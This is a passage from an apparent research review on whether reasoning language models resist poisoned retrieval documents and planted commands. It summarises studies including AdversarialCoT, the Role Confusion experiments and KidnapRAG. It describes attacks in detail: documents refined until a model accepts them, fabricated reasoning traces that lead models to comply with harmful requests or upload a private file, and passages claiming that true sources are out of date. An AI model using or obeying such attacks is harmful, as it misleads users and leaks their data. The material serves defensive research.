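| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but they differed widely in how much they used that judgment. Failure to recognize the better source can't explain this difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was 0.7 points even when the analysis included only scenarios where it had correctly identified the better source.

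Zhang, Jiang and Lu don't count either choice as correct, because the true state is unknown. But if the records are a fair guide and only two answers are possible, the odds favour the better source by (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or seven to one. A model forced to choose should follow that source every time. GPT-6 Sol did, so the gap is not a fixed property of language models. But the main results compare models rather than reasoning modes, so they don't show what closed the gap.

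Prompts could also narrow the gap. Restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighting evidence raised it to about 65 points for both. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time under every prompt, so the extra attention to past reliability did no harm there.

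The scenarios are much tidier than a search result because they specify each source's record and whether two reports come from the same observation. Given that information, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by only 5.7 points when another speaker relayed the same observation, but by 58.7 points when the second report had an independent basis. That skill would help against planted pages that copy one another, but web pages seldom show where their facts came from.

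### Could the tasks explain the disagreement?

In the workplace chats, the flaw was in a supporting statistic, so a model could reasonably doubt the statistic and still keep the estimate. In ordinary question answering, the doubt is usually about the answer itself. A model that writes "1951 is probably wrong" therefore has a much stronger reason to reject 1951 than Sonnet had to discard an analyst's estimate because of a bad interval.

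The measured influence of a false document also depends on the form of the answer. An estimate can move part of the way towards a source, so even weak influence shows up in the pull. A question about a bridge has no sensible answer between 1932 and 1951, so weak influence leaves the response unchanged. The same model could therefore seem easily swayed in one experiment and resistant in the other.

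What a model learned in training also affects how it can respond after identifying a source as doubtful. If the source is a page about a famous bridge, the model can fall back on its training, as DeepSeek-Chat did in the two-call defence. Training cannot supply the customer figures of an invented company, so in that case the model can only rely more on the remaining sources or refuse to answer.

A model's prior knowledge also makes it hard to show that noticing a false page stops the model from using it. A model is more likely to flag a false page when it already knows the right answer, and it would probably have answered those questions correctly without flagging anything. So if a reasoning model flags many documents and rarely follows the ones it flags, this may be due to what it already knew rather than its reasoning. A controlled test could add an accurate note about the conflict to a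 random half of the prompts and compare how often the model follows the false page with and without the note.

Given these differences, the gap between noticing a false document and not using it is plausibly smaller for short factual questions than for estimates and recommendations, especially in strong models. Reasoning could also narrow the gap in one task and not in another. But the studies that measured this gap with poisoned documents tested only standard models. The studies of recent reasoning models used flawed statistics or conflicting reports instead.

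## Do the gains survive attacks aimed at the reasoning itself?

The clearest gain for reasoning models so far is their resistance to planted commands, but researchers wrote those commands to fool standard models. Song and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026, using documents they had revised until a particular model accepted them. A small reasoning model did no better than a standard one against these documents.

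### Why resistance to old attacks says little

Attackers can choose whichever attack works best against each model, which shrinks the reasoning model's advantage even without new attacks. Of the older attacks in the May 2025 experiment, hijacking commands worked best against the standard model (65%), while PoisonedRAG's false claims worked best against the reasoning model (51%). The gap between those rates is 14 points, about the size of the margin of error, compared with 33 points for hijacking alone.

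Research on other defences suggests that new attacks adapted to the defence matter even more. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against planted commands and attempts to extract harmful content. None held up against attackers who knew the defence and worked hard to beat it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. Several defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could see the results and revise.

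We can't tell from these results how far a reasoning model's resistance to false claims would fall under attack. The tests used commands and harmful requests, whereas a planted false claim has to compete with true documents and the model's memory, which the attacker can't remove. On the other hand, the defences that failed were built to resist attacks, while any protection reasoning gives against poisoned documents is a by-product of training models mainly to solve problems.

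### Documents that imitate a reasoning trace

Song and colleagues' imitation hypothesis is that a model may mistake a document written like a reasoning trace for its own earlier reasoning. This is plausible because a language model receives its instructions, the question, the documents and the trace it has written so far as one stream of text, with markers showing where each part comes from. The model should treat a document as outside evidence and its own trace as work to build on. If it identifies its own reasoning partly by style, it may rely on a document in that style as if it were part of the trace.

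The simpler explanation is that such documents argue better. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could keep the argument and remove the style, then keep the style and make the argument absurd. If the documents succeed by imitation, their success should depend on the style and hardly at all on the quality of the argument. The reverse should hold if they succeed by persuasion.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, ran both tests, though with harmful requests instead of factual questions. They gave six OpenAI reasoning models 313 requests, with and without fabricated reasoning that justified complying. Without it, the models complied at most 4% of the time. With it, they complied 17–52% of the time in the GPT-5 family and more than 80% in the other three models. Both tests suggest that the attack works by imitating the style of the models'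 own reasoning. Rewording the same arguments without that style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, and absurd arguments did about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations of identical passages placed under different source markers. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how a model represents the source of a text. It gave the fabricated reasoning an average 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the reworded version.

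Another of their experiments tested planted commands by having an agent summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The command alone worked 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. With fabricated reasoning added, it worked 56–70% of the time. An attack aimed at the reasoning can therefore undo most of a reasoning model's protection, even when the model almost never follows ordinary planted commands.

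Imitating the model's reasoning might not work as well for false facts. A model only has to treat a forbidden request as allowed to comply with it, but it has to disregard four documents that give 1932 to answer that the bridge opened in 1951. An absurd argument for 1951 might fail even if it sounded just like the model's own reasoning. Song and colleagues didn't run either of the tests that would separate the effect of style from the effect of argument.

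### One document, revised until it works

*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested refined versions of these documents on three large reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. The researchers took 100 questions from each of MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA and planted one document per question. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote each one and could revise it up to three times after seeing the system's response. The system searched once and retrieved five passages. The researchers checked by hand whether each final answer was the attacker's.

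| Model | Questions | ASR, first draft | ASR, refined | Conditional rate, first draft | Conditional rate, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MS MARCO | 35% | 67% | 47.9% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Natural Questions | 28% | 66% | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | HotpotQA | 39% | 75% | 45.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 | MS MARCO | 40% | 71% | 52.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 | Natural Questions | 34% | 74% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
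| Qwen3 | HotpotQA | 47% | 80% | 54.7% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | MS MARCO | 29% | 59% | 38.7% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | Natural Questions | 21% | 52% | 23.3% | 53.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | HotpotQA | 39% | 71% | 45.9% | 74.0% |

(GLM-4.5's refined figures for MS MARCO don't fit together. The retriever returned 92% of the documents, so a conditional rate of 56.5% implies an ASR of 52%, not 59%.)

Refinement raised the average attack success rate from 35% to 68%. Retrieval success rose from 83% to 95%, which alone would have added only about 5 points. Most of the gain came from revised documents whose earlier versions the models had read and rejected. A single false document among five was therefore enough to mislead large reasoning models on most questions, if the attacker could learn from failures.

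Some of the rise may come from repeated tries. The models' answers varied somewhat from run to run, and the revisions stopped at the first success. If a document had an independent 35% chance of working each time, at least one of four tries would succeed 1 − 0.65⁴ = 82% of the time, even if the text never improved. Real answers are far less random than that, so the effect is probably much smaller. Testing each finished document again would measure the effect, but Song and colleagues don't mention doing so.

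The attacker also had unusually good access. *AdversarialCoT* lets the attacker see only the system's outputs, but those include the reasoning trace and the list of retrieved documents. An attacker would have much less information about a service that hid both.

### The advantage over a standard model

The three large models have no standard counterparts in this experiment, so their results don't show whether reasoning helped. To test that, Song and colleagues returned to the two 7-billion-parameter models from 2025 and the MS MARCO questions. The refined attack succeeded 72% of the time against the standard model and 74% against the reasoning model. The attack's first drafts succeeded 53% and 56% of the time, close to the 56% and 61% for reasoning-style documents in 2025.

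Reasoning did 2 points worse against this attack, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The true effect could be anywhere from a 10-point gain to a 14-point loss, which rules out an advantage as large as the 33 points against hijacking.

Refinement affected small and large models differently. When retrieved, the first drafts already misled the two small models about three-quarters of the time, so refinement helped the attack mainly by making the documents easier to retrieve. DeepSeek-R1 was initially much harder to mislead than the small model trained to imitate it. On MS MARCO, retrieved first drafts misled DeepSeek-R1 47.9% of the time and the small model 75.7% of the time. After refinement, the rates were 74.4% and 81.3%, which narrowed the gap from 28 points to 7.

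The comparison between the new attack and the older ones is much less certain, because Song and colleagues refined only their own attack. Their headline improvement of 23 points compares their refined document (74%) with an unrefined PoisonedRAG passage (51%) on the small reasoning model. Before refinement, their document leads by only 5 points. The results for the older attacks also match the 2025 results in every cell, so they probably come from the earlier experiment. Song and colleagues explain that their feedback method works on documents structured like reasoning, and they leave its extension to other attacks for future work. An ordinary false claim might also become much more effective after three revisions. The uneven refinement doesn't affect the comparison of 72% with 74%, since both models faced the same procedure.

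The experiment also provides little evidence on whether imitating a model's reasoning helps the attack. If reasoning models treat these documents as their own reasoning, the style should help more against them than against standard models. The first drafts did 5 points better than PoisonedRAG's passages against the reasoning model and 5 points worse against the standard one. That is the expected direction, but the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 19 points. The refined documents don't isolate the effect of style because each revision could change both the style and the argument.

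### Do the documents work on other models?

Song and colleagues then took the documents they had refined against one large model and tested them on the other two. The table gives the change in ASR.

| Refined against | Tried on | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-4.5 | −31% | −37% | −56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | −6% | +9% | −42% |
| GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | −20% | −30% | −35% |
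| GLM-4.5 | Qwen3 | +19% | +18% | −19% |
| Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | −42% | −49% | −58% |
| Qwen3 | GLM-4.5 | −31% | −43% | −65% |

*AdversarialCoT* doesn't say whether these drops are in percentage points or proportions. In the worst case for the attacker, documents developed against Qwen3 on Natural Questions succeeded 74% of the time against Qwen3 itself. Their success rate against GLM-4.5 would be 9% if the drop is in percentage points, or 26% if it is proportional. Either way, an attacker who can't practise on the target system usually does worse, but often still has some success.

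All three increases were on Qwen3, the most vulnerable model, and two of them came from documents refined against GLM-4.5, the most resistant. That would be surprising if each document worked by imitating one model's style. A document that can mislead a resistant model may be more persuasive in general. The decreases are harder to interpret because they could reflect differences in the models' styles or knowledge, or the first success could have been partly luck.

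### How much does a model trust its own trace?

The imitation hypothesis also depends on a model following a false claim that it mistakes for its own reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, where "retrieval" means recall from the model's memory, not a document search. They took questions that a model answered correctly and inserted a misleading cue into its reasoning trace, such as a remark that an expert favours another answer. Separately, they briefly trained the model on a wrong answer to alter its memory. The table shows how often each change produced the intended wrong answer on 400 questions without multiple-choice options.

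| Model | Cue in the trace | Altered memory | Both, same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3% | 32.0% | 65.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 77.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2% | 9.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Reasoning and stored knowledge each shifted the answer, and they had more effect together. A false claim that matches an error in the model's stored knowledge will therefore be harder to filter out than one that contradicts that knowledge. Sound reasoning in the trace also doesn't guarantee a sound answer, because the answer doesn't come from the trace alone.

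The reasoning model in Song and colleagues' 7B comparison is R1-Qwen-7B, the model most easily swayed by a cue. DeepSeek produced it by distillation, and Wang and colleagues found that distilled models generally followed cues more often than models trained with reinforcement learning. They also trained R1-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions. In a test where the cue and the altered memory favoured different wrong answers, the share of answers that followed the cue fell from 76% to 36%, while the share that followed the altered memory rose from 6% to 23%. Larger models were better at resisting both the cue and the altered memory, so the 7B comparison may well understate how much protection reasoning gives in stronger models.

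Qwen3-8B's result doesn't fit the imitation hypothesis well. A cue that was actually in the model's trace changed its answer only 18% of the time, whereas *AdversarialCoT*'s documents succeeded against Qwen3 about 80% of the time when the retriever returned them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the cue was short, the documents argued at length, and the two Qwen3 models may differ in size. But they suggest that sounding like the model's own reasoning isn't enough, and that the content of a document's argument also matters.

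### Training on corrupted reasoning

If models trust their reasoning traces too much, developers could train them to check them. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach this, because it rewards correct answers only when the model starts from a clean prompt. A model may learn to catch some of its own mistakes, but it isn't specifically trained on traces that someone has corrupted.

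The GASP method trains one model in two roles, starting from a mathematics problem that the model solves reliably. As the polluter, the model rewrites a short stretch of a correct solution to introduce an error. As the agent, it continues from the corrupted solution. The agent earns a reward for reaching the correct answer, and the polluter earns one when the agent fails, so the errors get harder to catch as the agent improves.

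At first the agent almost never recovers, which leaves it little to learn from. Training compares a group of G attempts at the same problem, and it needs at least one success to compare with the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^G.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only about 6% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success. Li and colleagues therefore also train the agent to imitate short corrections, which the model itself writes after seeing the correct and corrupted versions side by side.

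Four models were tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with errors written by GPT-5, which was not used in the training.

| Model | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.8% | 78.5% | 58.7% | 70.3% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 10.2% | 79.7% | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 93.7% |

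On problems each model reliably solved without corruption, accuracy rose from 12–15% to 96–99%. The test's design makes high accuracy somewhat easier to reach, though. The two smallest models ended up more accurate with a corrupted solution than with none, probably because the text before the error was a correct start on the problem.

Accuracy on corrupted problems depended heavily on the quality of the errors used in training. It reached only 23–40% when the polluter didn't learn, but 74–83% when GPT-5 was the polluter during training, nearly as high as with the full method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* similarly found that training on attacks gives fragile protection when the examples aren't varied enough.

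Ye and colleagues warn that a model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation can protect itself only by distrusting both, which loses some of the benefit of reasoning. GASP's results on clean problems are mildly reassuring, since accuracy rose for all four models. But some of that rise may come from the extra practice in mathematics, and the main results don't include a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary training.

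It's unclear whether this would help against poisoned documents, because Li and colleagues didn't test retrieval. A model can catch an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but it can't work out the year a bridge opened. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a related method, somewhat closer to retrieval, that trains a model against misleading hints that adapt to its weaknesses while it continues to practise on clean questions. For retrieval, the training would also need documents that are right when the model's memory is wrong. Otherwise, the model could earn its reward by ignoring documents. GPT-5 wrote its errors without adjusting them to the models that GASP had trained, so even the 96–99% result was measured against a fixed attack.

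## Does searching again and reading more protect the system?

Song and colleagues' refined documents misled large reasoning models on most questions, but those models searched only once and had five passages to read. A system that searches again, or reads far more text, might find enough true evidence to reject a false document. Korn tested one reasoning model in four setups, and false documents misled it much less often with either change. But of the questions the model could otherwise answer, a document telling it to distrust its other sources still fooled it on 44% when it searched repeatedly and 24% when it had far more text to read.

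*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of attacks on retrievers, notes that an attack that succeeds on one search may not last through the whole process, because the model writes its own next query. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, stresses that more searches also find more planted text. If each search had an independent 20% chance of returning a poisoned page, the chance of getting at least one in five searches would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. The extra searches would have to bring in enough true evidence to make up for that.

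### One reasoning model in four designs

Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, with one poisoned document for each question. The test included only questions whose correct answer appeared in the retriever's top ten passages, so every system had some true evidence. Every system used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, for every step, at its default medium effort. The single-pass system read ten passages together. The agentic system could search any number of times, ten passages at a time, and open individual documents. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and proposed an answer. They saw one another's answers and could revise their own over several rounds, and then another copy wrote the final response.

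The fourth design, recursive reading, comes from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). A program stores the full text outside the prompt, and the model at first sees only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and sends some of them to further model calls. It stores the results, looks at a shortened version of them, and continues until it has an answer. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces, while Korn used GPT-5-mini for both. To build the text for each question, Korn took the retriever's top 100 passages and added every other passage from the same Wikipedia articles, for a total of typically about 2,600 passages.

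Korn tested two poisoned documents that gave the same wrong answer. One was a plain false passage in the style of the collection. The stronger one, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added a claim that sources giving the true answer were out of date. The table gives the attack success rate against each system, counting only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which the poisoned document was in the text available to it.

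| Design | Plain false passage | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic search | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Multi-agent debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | 16.1% | 24.4% |

In a standard pipeline, reasoning over a single set of search results was not enough to filter out one false document. The stronger document misled a reasoning model on about four questions in five, although the model had nine other passages to compare it with. The plain passage misled it on half.

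Korn tested no standard model, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse one would have done. A loose comparison suggests the difference might be small. With single-pass retrieval on the same question set, the attacker's answer appeared in about 92% of GPT-5-mini's responses, and the attack's inventors had reported 95%. However, they tested other models and checked whether each response contained the text of the attacker's answer, while Korn used a model to judge the responses.

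The design of the system made no difference on some questions. The stronger attack succeeded against all four designs on 13% of all questions and against none on 12%. The correct answers to the most vulnerable questions had a median length of 15 characters, compared with 56 for the most resistant. Korn suggests it may be easier to invent a convincing replacement for a name or a date than for a longer explanation.

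### Wrong answers, hedges and warnings

A separate call to GPT-5-mini, at high effort, sorted every response into one of seven categories. Three were for correct responses (confident, uncertain, or accompanied by a warning about a conflicting document), two were for wrong responses (confident or uncertain), and the other two were for hedging and giving no answer. The next table combines these categories for the stronger attack, over all 921 questions.

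| Design | Correct | Hedged | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 16.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 72.6% |
| Agentic search | 51.5% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 29.3% |
| Multi-agent debate | 26.8% | 52.2% | 19.4% | 1.5% |
| Recursive reading | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 29.2% |

Agentic search and recursive reading gave wrong answers equally often, and the gap of nearly 20 points between their attack success rates comes mostly from hedging. Korn defines a successful attack as a response that contains the attacker's answer and doesn't produce the correct one, but the totals make sense only if most hedged responses count as successes. For example, the debate system gave a wrong answer on only 14 questions, but its attack success rate over all questions was 51.9%.

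Whether recursive reading is safer than agentic search therefore depends on how harmful a hedged answer is. Someone who reads that the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1951 knows to check the date, unlike someone who reads only "1951". Recursive reading produced more correct answers. It also made more mistakes on the unpoisoned collection (6.8% of questions, against 2.3% for agentic search), so the attack added about 22 percentage points of wrong answers to one system and 27 to the other.

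Under the stronger attack, the judge marked 7.5% of single-pass responses as correct with a warning, compared with 12.7% for recursive reading, 14.9% for agentic search and 21.6% for debate. The true rates are probably about half as high. When Korn compared the judge with human labels on 384 responses, the judge caught all 16 real warnings but also marked 17 other responses as warnings, a precision of 48.5%. With so few cases, the precision could plausibly range from about 31% to 66%. The debate figure is even less informative because the judge marked 17.0% of debate responses as warnings when the collection contained no poisoned documents.

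Even at face value, these figures mean that the systems usually resisted the false document without mentioning it. Recursive reading gave a correct answer on 69% of questions and a warning on at most 13%. That is good for the person asking the question, but it leaves the operator unaware that someone has tampered with the collection. (The judge saw only the final responses, so the model may have noticed more conflicts in its reasoning.)

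### Why agentic search helped

Some responses fit Korn's idea of an implicit majority vote. When asked who became Wipro's chief executive in 2016, the agent reported that several documents named one man and a single document named another, and it chose the majority answer.

But the single-pass system could have taken the same vote. Both systems used the same retriever, so an agent that began by searching for the question would have received much the same ten passages. The improvement may come from something other than additional evidence, such as the agent's instructions or its tendency to describe its sources before it answers. The typical agentic response took 11.0 seconds, against 6.4 for single-pass retrieval, which leaves little time for repeated searching. Limiting the agent to one search would show how much the later searches contribute, but Korn did not run that test.

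A majority vote would also explain why the stronger attack worked so much better. Suppose nine pages say that a bridge opened in 1932 and a tenth says 1951. If the tenth also says that many older sources wrongly give 1932, a reader who believes it will expect the other pages to disagree, so their number no longer counts against it. On questions where the model received the poisoned document under both attacks, the stronger wording raised the attack success rate by 30 points for agentic search, almost as much as the 32 points for single-pass retrieval. The increase was only 8 points for recursive reading, and debate showed no clear change. Agentic search therefore still did better than single-pass retrieval, but it did little to reduce the effect of the more persuasive wording.

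Korn goes further and argues that the search loop amplifies the attacker's language. When agentic search gave a wrong answer, it repeated one of the attack's typical phrases 63% of the time, against 34% for single-pass retrieval. This is weak evidence for amplification. The agent tends to narrate its search, while the single-pass system sometimes answers with only a name, and a longer response is more likely to contain any given phrase. The single-pass system also repeated the attacker's phrases on more questions overall, about 227 compared with 170, because it gave many more wrong answers.

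### A debate that rarely reaches a verdict

With no poisoned documents in the collection, the debate system answered only 56.6% of questions correctly, hedged on 29.6%, and gave no answer on 11.7%. The other three designs answered about 92% correctly. The debate system's results under attack are therefore weak evidence about debate in general.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) proposed the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They wanted a system that would reject misinformation but still return every valid answer to an ambiguous question, such as the birth years of two people called Michael Jordan. A system built for that purpose might therefore list both 1932 and 1951. Korn's version also differed from the published design because its copies read one another's raw answers between rounds. Wang and colleagues describe a separate component, the aggregator,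 that summarises each round and tries to resolve the inconsistencies.

In the original experiments, debate helped three standard models. The table shows their accuracy on FaithEval, where each question comes with conflicting documents and has one correct answer.

| Model | No documents | Single-pass retrieval | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
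| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

Much of the improvement came from the aggregator, which Wang and colleagues credit with 19 points of Llama's accuracy, compared with about 5 for the repeated rounds. So Korn's result may reflect a poor way of settling disagreements rather than a basic weakness of giving each document its own reader.

Longer debates can also make a model rely more on the text it is given, whether or not that text is true. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy with true text rose from 70% after one round of debate to 96% after three, but its accuracy with false text fell from 57% to 46%.

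### Ten passages or 2,600?

The stronger attack succeeded least often against recursive reading. But recursive reading also had about 260 times as many passages as single-pass retrieval, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection came from dilution and how much from cross-checking, the two explanations Korn gives.

A third possibility is that the model never read the false document. Korn counts a poisoned document as available if it appears anywhere in the stored text, but the model reads only the parts its code selects. The results for individual questions give this explanation some support. The plain false passage fooled the recursive system on 172 questions, but on 59 of them (34%) the stronger document did not fool it, even though it argued for the same wrong answer. This happened on 10 of 302 questions (3%) for single-pass retrieval and 12 of 105 (11%) for agentic search. Much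 of the recursive system's resistance may therefore have depended on which passages its code selected in each run.

The recursive system resisted the plain false passage well, even though the passage was in its text for about 94.5% of questions, against 61.5% for the other designs. Korn argues that dilution therefore can't be the whole explanation. But dilution depends on how much true text surrounds a false passage, not how often the passage appears, so this result isn't evidence against dilution.

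The greater exposure did have a downside. Among all the questions that each system could answer correctly without an attack, including those for which the retriever missed the plain false passage, the passage succeeded on 16.1% for recursive reading and 9.4% for agentic search. An operator worried mainly about ordinary errors in a collection would do better with agentic search. Korn estimates that it also costs much less, about a tenth of a cent per question compared with six cents for recursive reading, which typically took 80 seconds.

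Making a prompt longer doesn't seem to be enough on its own to stop planted commands from working. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) put commands into material such as CVs and papers under peer review, with thousands to tens of thousands of tokens in each prompt. Even simple commands often succeeded, including against recent defences. False claims may be different because, unlike an order in a CV to recommend the candidate, a wrong opening year for a bridge can be contradicted by further passages on the subject.

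The obvious test is to put the same 2,600 passages into one long prompt. Korn considered this infeasible because about 90% of the texts exceeded GPT-5-mini's context window, which Korn gave as 128,000 tokens. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* developer page lists 128,000 tokens as the model's output limit and 400,000 as its context window. Reserving the maximum output would still leave 272,000 tokens for the prompt. The median text was about 212,000 tokens, so the test was possible for at least half the questions.

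A test that gives the model all the text in a single long prompt would need its own measure of accuracy without the false document, because models also tend to make more mistakes on long prompts. On one task with 131,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 44% when it read everything at once and 56% with recursive reading. If the model resisted the false document as well with a single long prompt as with recursive reading, the protection would come from the amount of text. If it did much worse with the single prompt, the protection would come from the code and separate model calls used in recursive reading.

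### When the attack fails but the answer is still wrong

Search loops looked far safer with reasoning models when *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older attacks on two agentic RAG frameworks. ReAct, which alternates written thoughts with searches, ran two standard models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. WebThinker, which is designed for reasoning models, ran QwQ-32B and a version of the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 trained to work with it. Each system answered 100 questions from each of three sets that require combining several facts: HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

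Five of the attacks use planted commands. The table compares their average results with those of PoisonedRAG's false claims, over the three question sets. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer.

| System | ASR, commands | ASR, false claims | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, commands | Accuracy, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 29% | 7% | 53% | 26% | 31% |
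| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 4% | 56% | 38% | 39% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 3% | 4% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| WebThinker, R1-32B | 0.4% | 6% | 48% | 47% | 33% |

The two reasoning systems almost never followed the planted commands, and their accuracy barely changed. This protection matches what Song and colleagues found when their models searched only once. False claims rarely produced the attacker's answer in any of the four systems, so the reasoning systems had no advantage against them.

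The false claims still reduced accuracy substantially. QwQ's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 57% to 34%, well beyond the margin of error of about 13 points, although the attack success rate was only 2%. Across the three question sets, QwQ, R1 and Llama each lost about 30% of their clean accuracy, and Qwen2.5 lost 41%. The systems often gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's, whereas a system that filtered out the false documents would have kept its correct answers.

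Part of the reason may be that planted documents crowded out true ones. Choi and colleagues planted five documents for each search query they had seen the system make, and WebThinker retrieved five documents per search, so some searches may have returned only planted documents. But they planted just as many commands, and those did not reduce QwQ's accuracy. QwQ may have recognised the commands as useless and then searched again or relied on its memory. A false claim looks like an answer to the query, so the model may be less likely to search again, and on questions with several steps, one wrong intermediate fact can make the final answer wrong.

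The experiment also can't show that reasoning caused the resistance to commands, because the framework and the model changed together. The ReAct models could write only 100 tokens at each step, while WebThinker allowed 4,096. WebThinker also used an auxiliary model, Qwen2.5-32B, which may have removed some of the commands if it condensed the retrieved pages before the reasoning model received them. Standard models also differ widely, since replacing Qwen2.5 with Llama in the same framework cut the success rate for commands from 29% to 7%.

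Spotlighting, a defence that changes the prompt to mark retrieved text as outside material, reduced the commands' success rate against Qwen2.5 from 29% to 3%, the same as for QwQ with no defence. But Qwen2.5's accuracy under attack rose only from 26% to 36%, still far below its 53% without an attack. Comparing only attack success would therefore miss that Qwen2.5 still lost a third of its correct answers, while QwQ lost almost none.

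The choice of target answer also limits the results. In the main experiment, the attacker wanted the system to output a harmful phrase, which a model might refuse to write whatever its sources contain. An appendix repeats the test with a line of database code, which a model has no such reason to refuse. The older attacks still succeeded at most 11% of the time in WebThinker, compared with up to 45% in ReAct, so refusal probably doesn't explain most of the difference. But neither a harmful phrase nor a line of code makes sense as an answer to a question about a film or a battle, so a model can reject either one without weighing any evidence. Korn's wrong answers were plausible, so the 44% success rate against agentic search is a better guide to misinformation than the low figures for WebThinker.

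The database code also produced the largest gap between attack success and lost accuracy. On 2WikiMultihopQA, neither reasoning system ever output the code when given PoisonedRAG's documents, but QwQ's accuracy still fell from 57% to 37% and R1's from 58% to 36%.

All these attacks are designed to produce the target answer from a single retrieved document. Choi and colleagues spread an attack over several searches, and it succeeded 23–57% of the time against the reasoning systems and 39–78% of the time against the others.

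## Do the results hold for long research tasks on the web?

A research agent takes an open question, searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. In tests from 2026, a single false document often led to a false conclusion in the report. Most of these tests didn't include a standard RAG system for comparison. The main exception found that reasoning models resisted bad pages better on average, but when they searched only once, most still passed on misinformation in at least three-quarters of cases.

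### From an answer to a report

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides a research agent's work into retrieval, planning, weighing the evidence and writing. Standard RAG searches once, while a research agent splits the question into parts, writes its own queries and may search tens or hundreds of times. Many agents also keep notes and write the report partly from them. A false claim that gets into the notes may lose the details that made it look doubtful, such as who published it.

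Success is also harder to measure. A grader can check a short answer about a bridge for "1932" or "1951", but a 20-page report has no single correct string and may be wrong in only one paragraph. Researchers therefore usually choose one false conclusion in advance and use a judge model to check whether the report endorses it. This method misses other damage, such as true findings that the report omits because the false page took their place.

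### The comparison with standard RAG

The most direct evidence comes from *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks, including misinformation and planted commands. Each case pairs a harmless question with one unreliable web page, which they added to the end of the real Google results for the agent's first search. They used a judge model to check each response for specific signs that the page had misled the agent. The judge's verdicts matched those of human raters on at least 96% of 200 responses.

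They compared three designs:

- a search workflow, which searches once with the user's exact words and then answers;
- tool calling, where the model chooses its own queries and can search up to three times;
- a deep research scaffold, which splits up the question, searches in up to three rounds, and reviews its findings between rounds.

With a standard model, the search workflow is standard RAG applied to the open web. With GPT-4.1-mini, this workflow had the highest attack success rate, 90.5% across all five risks.

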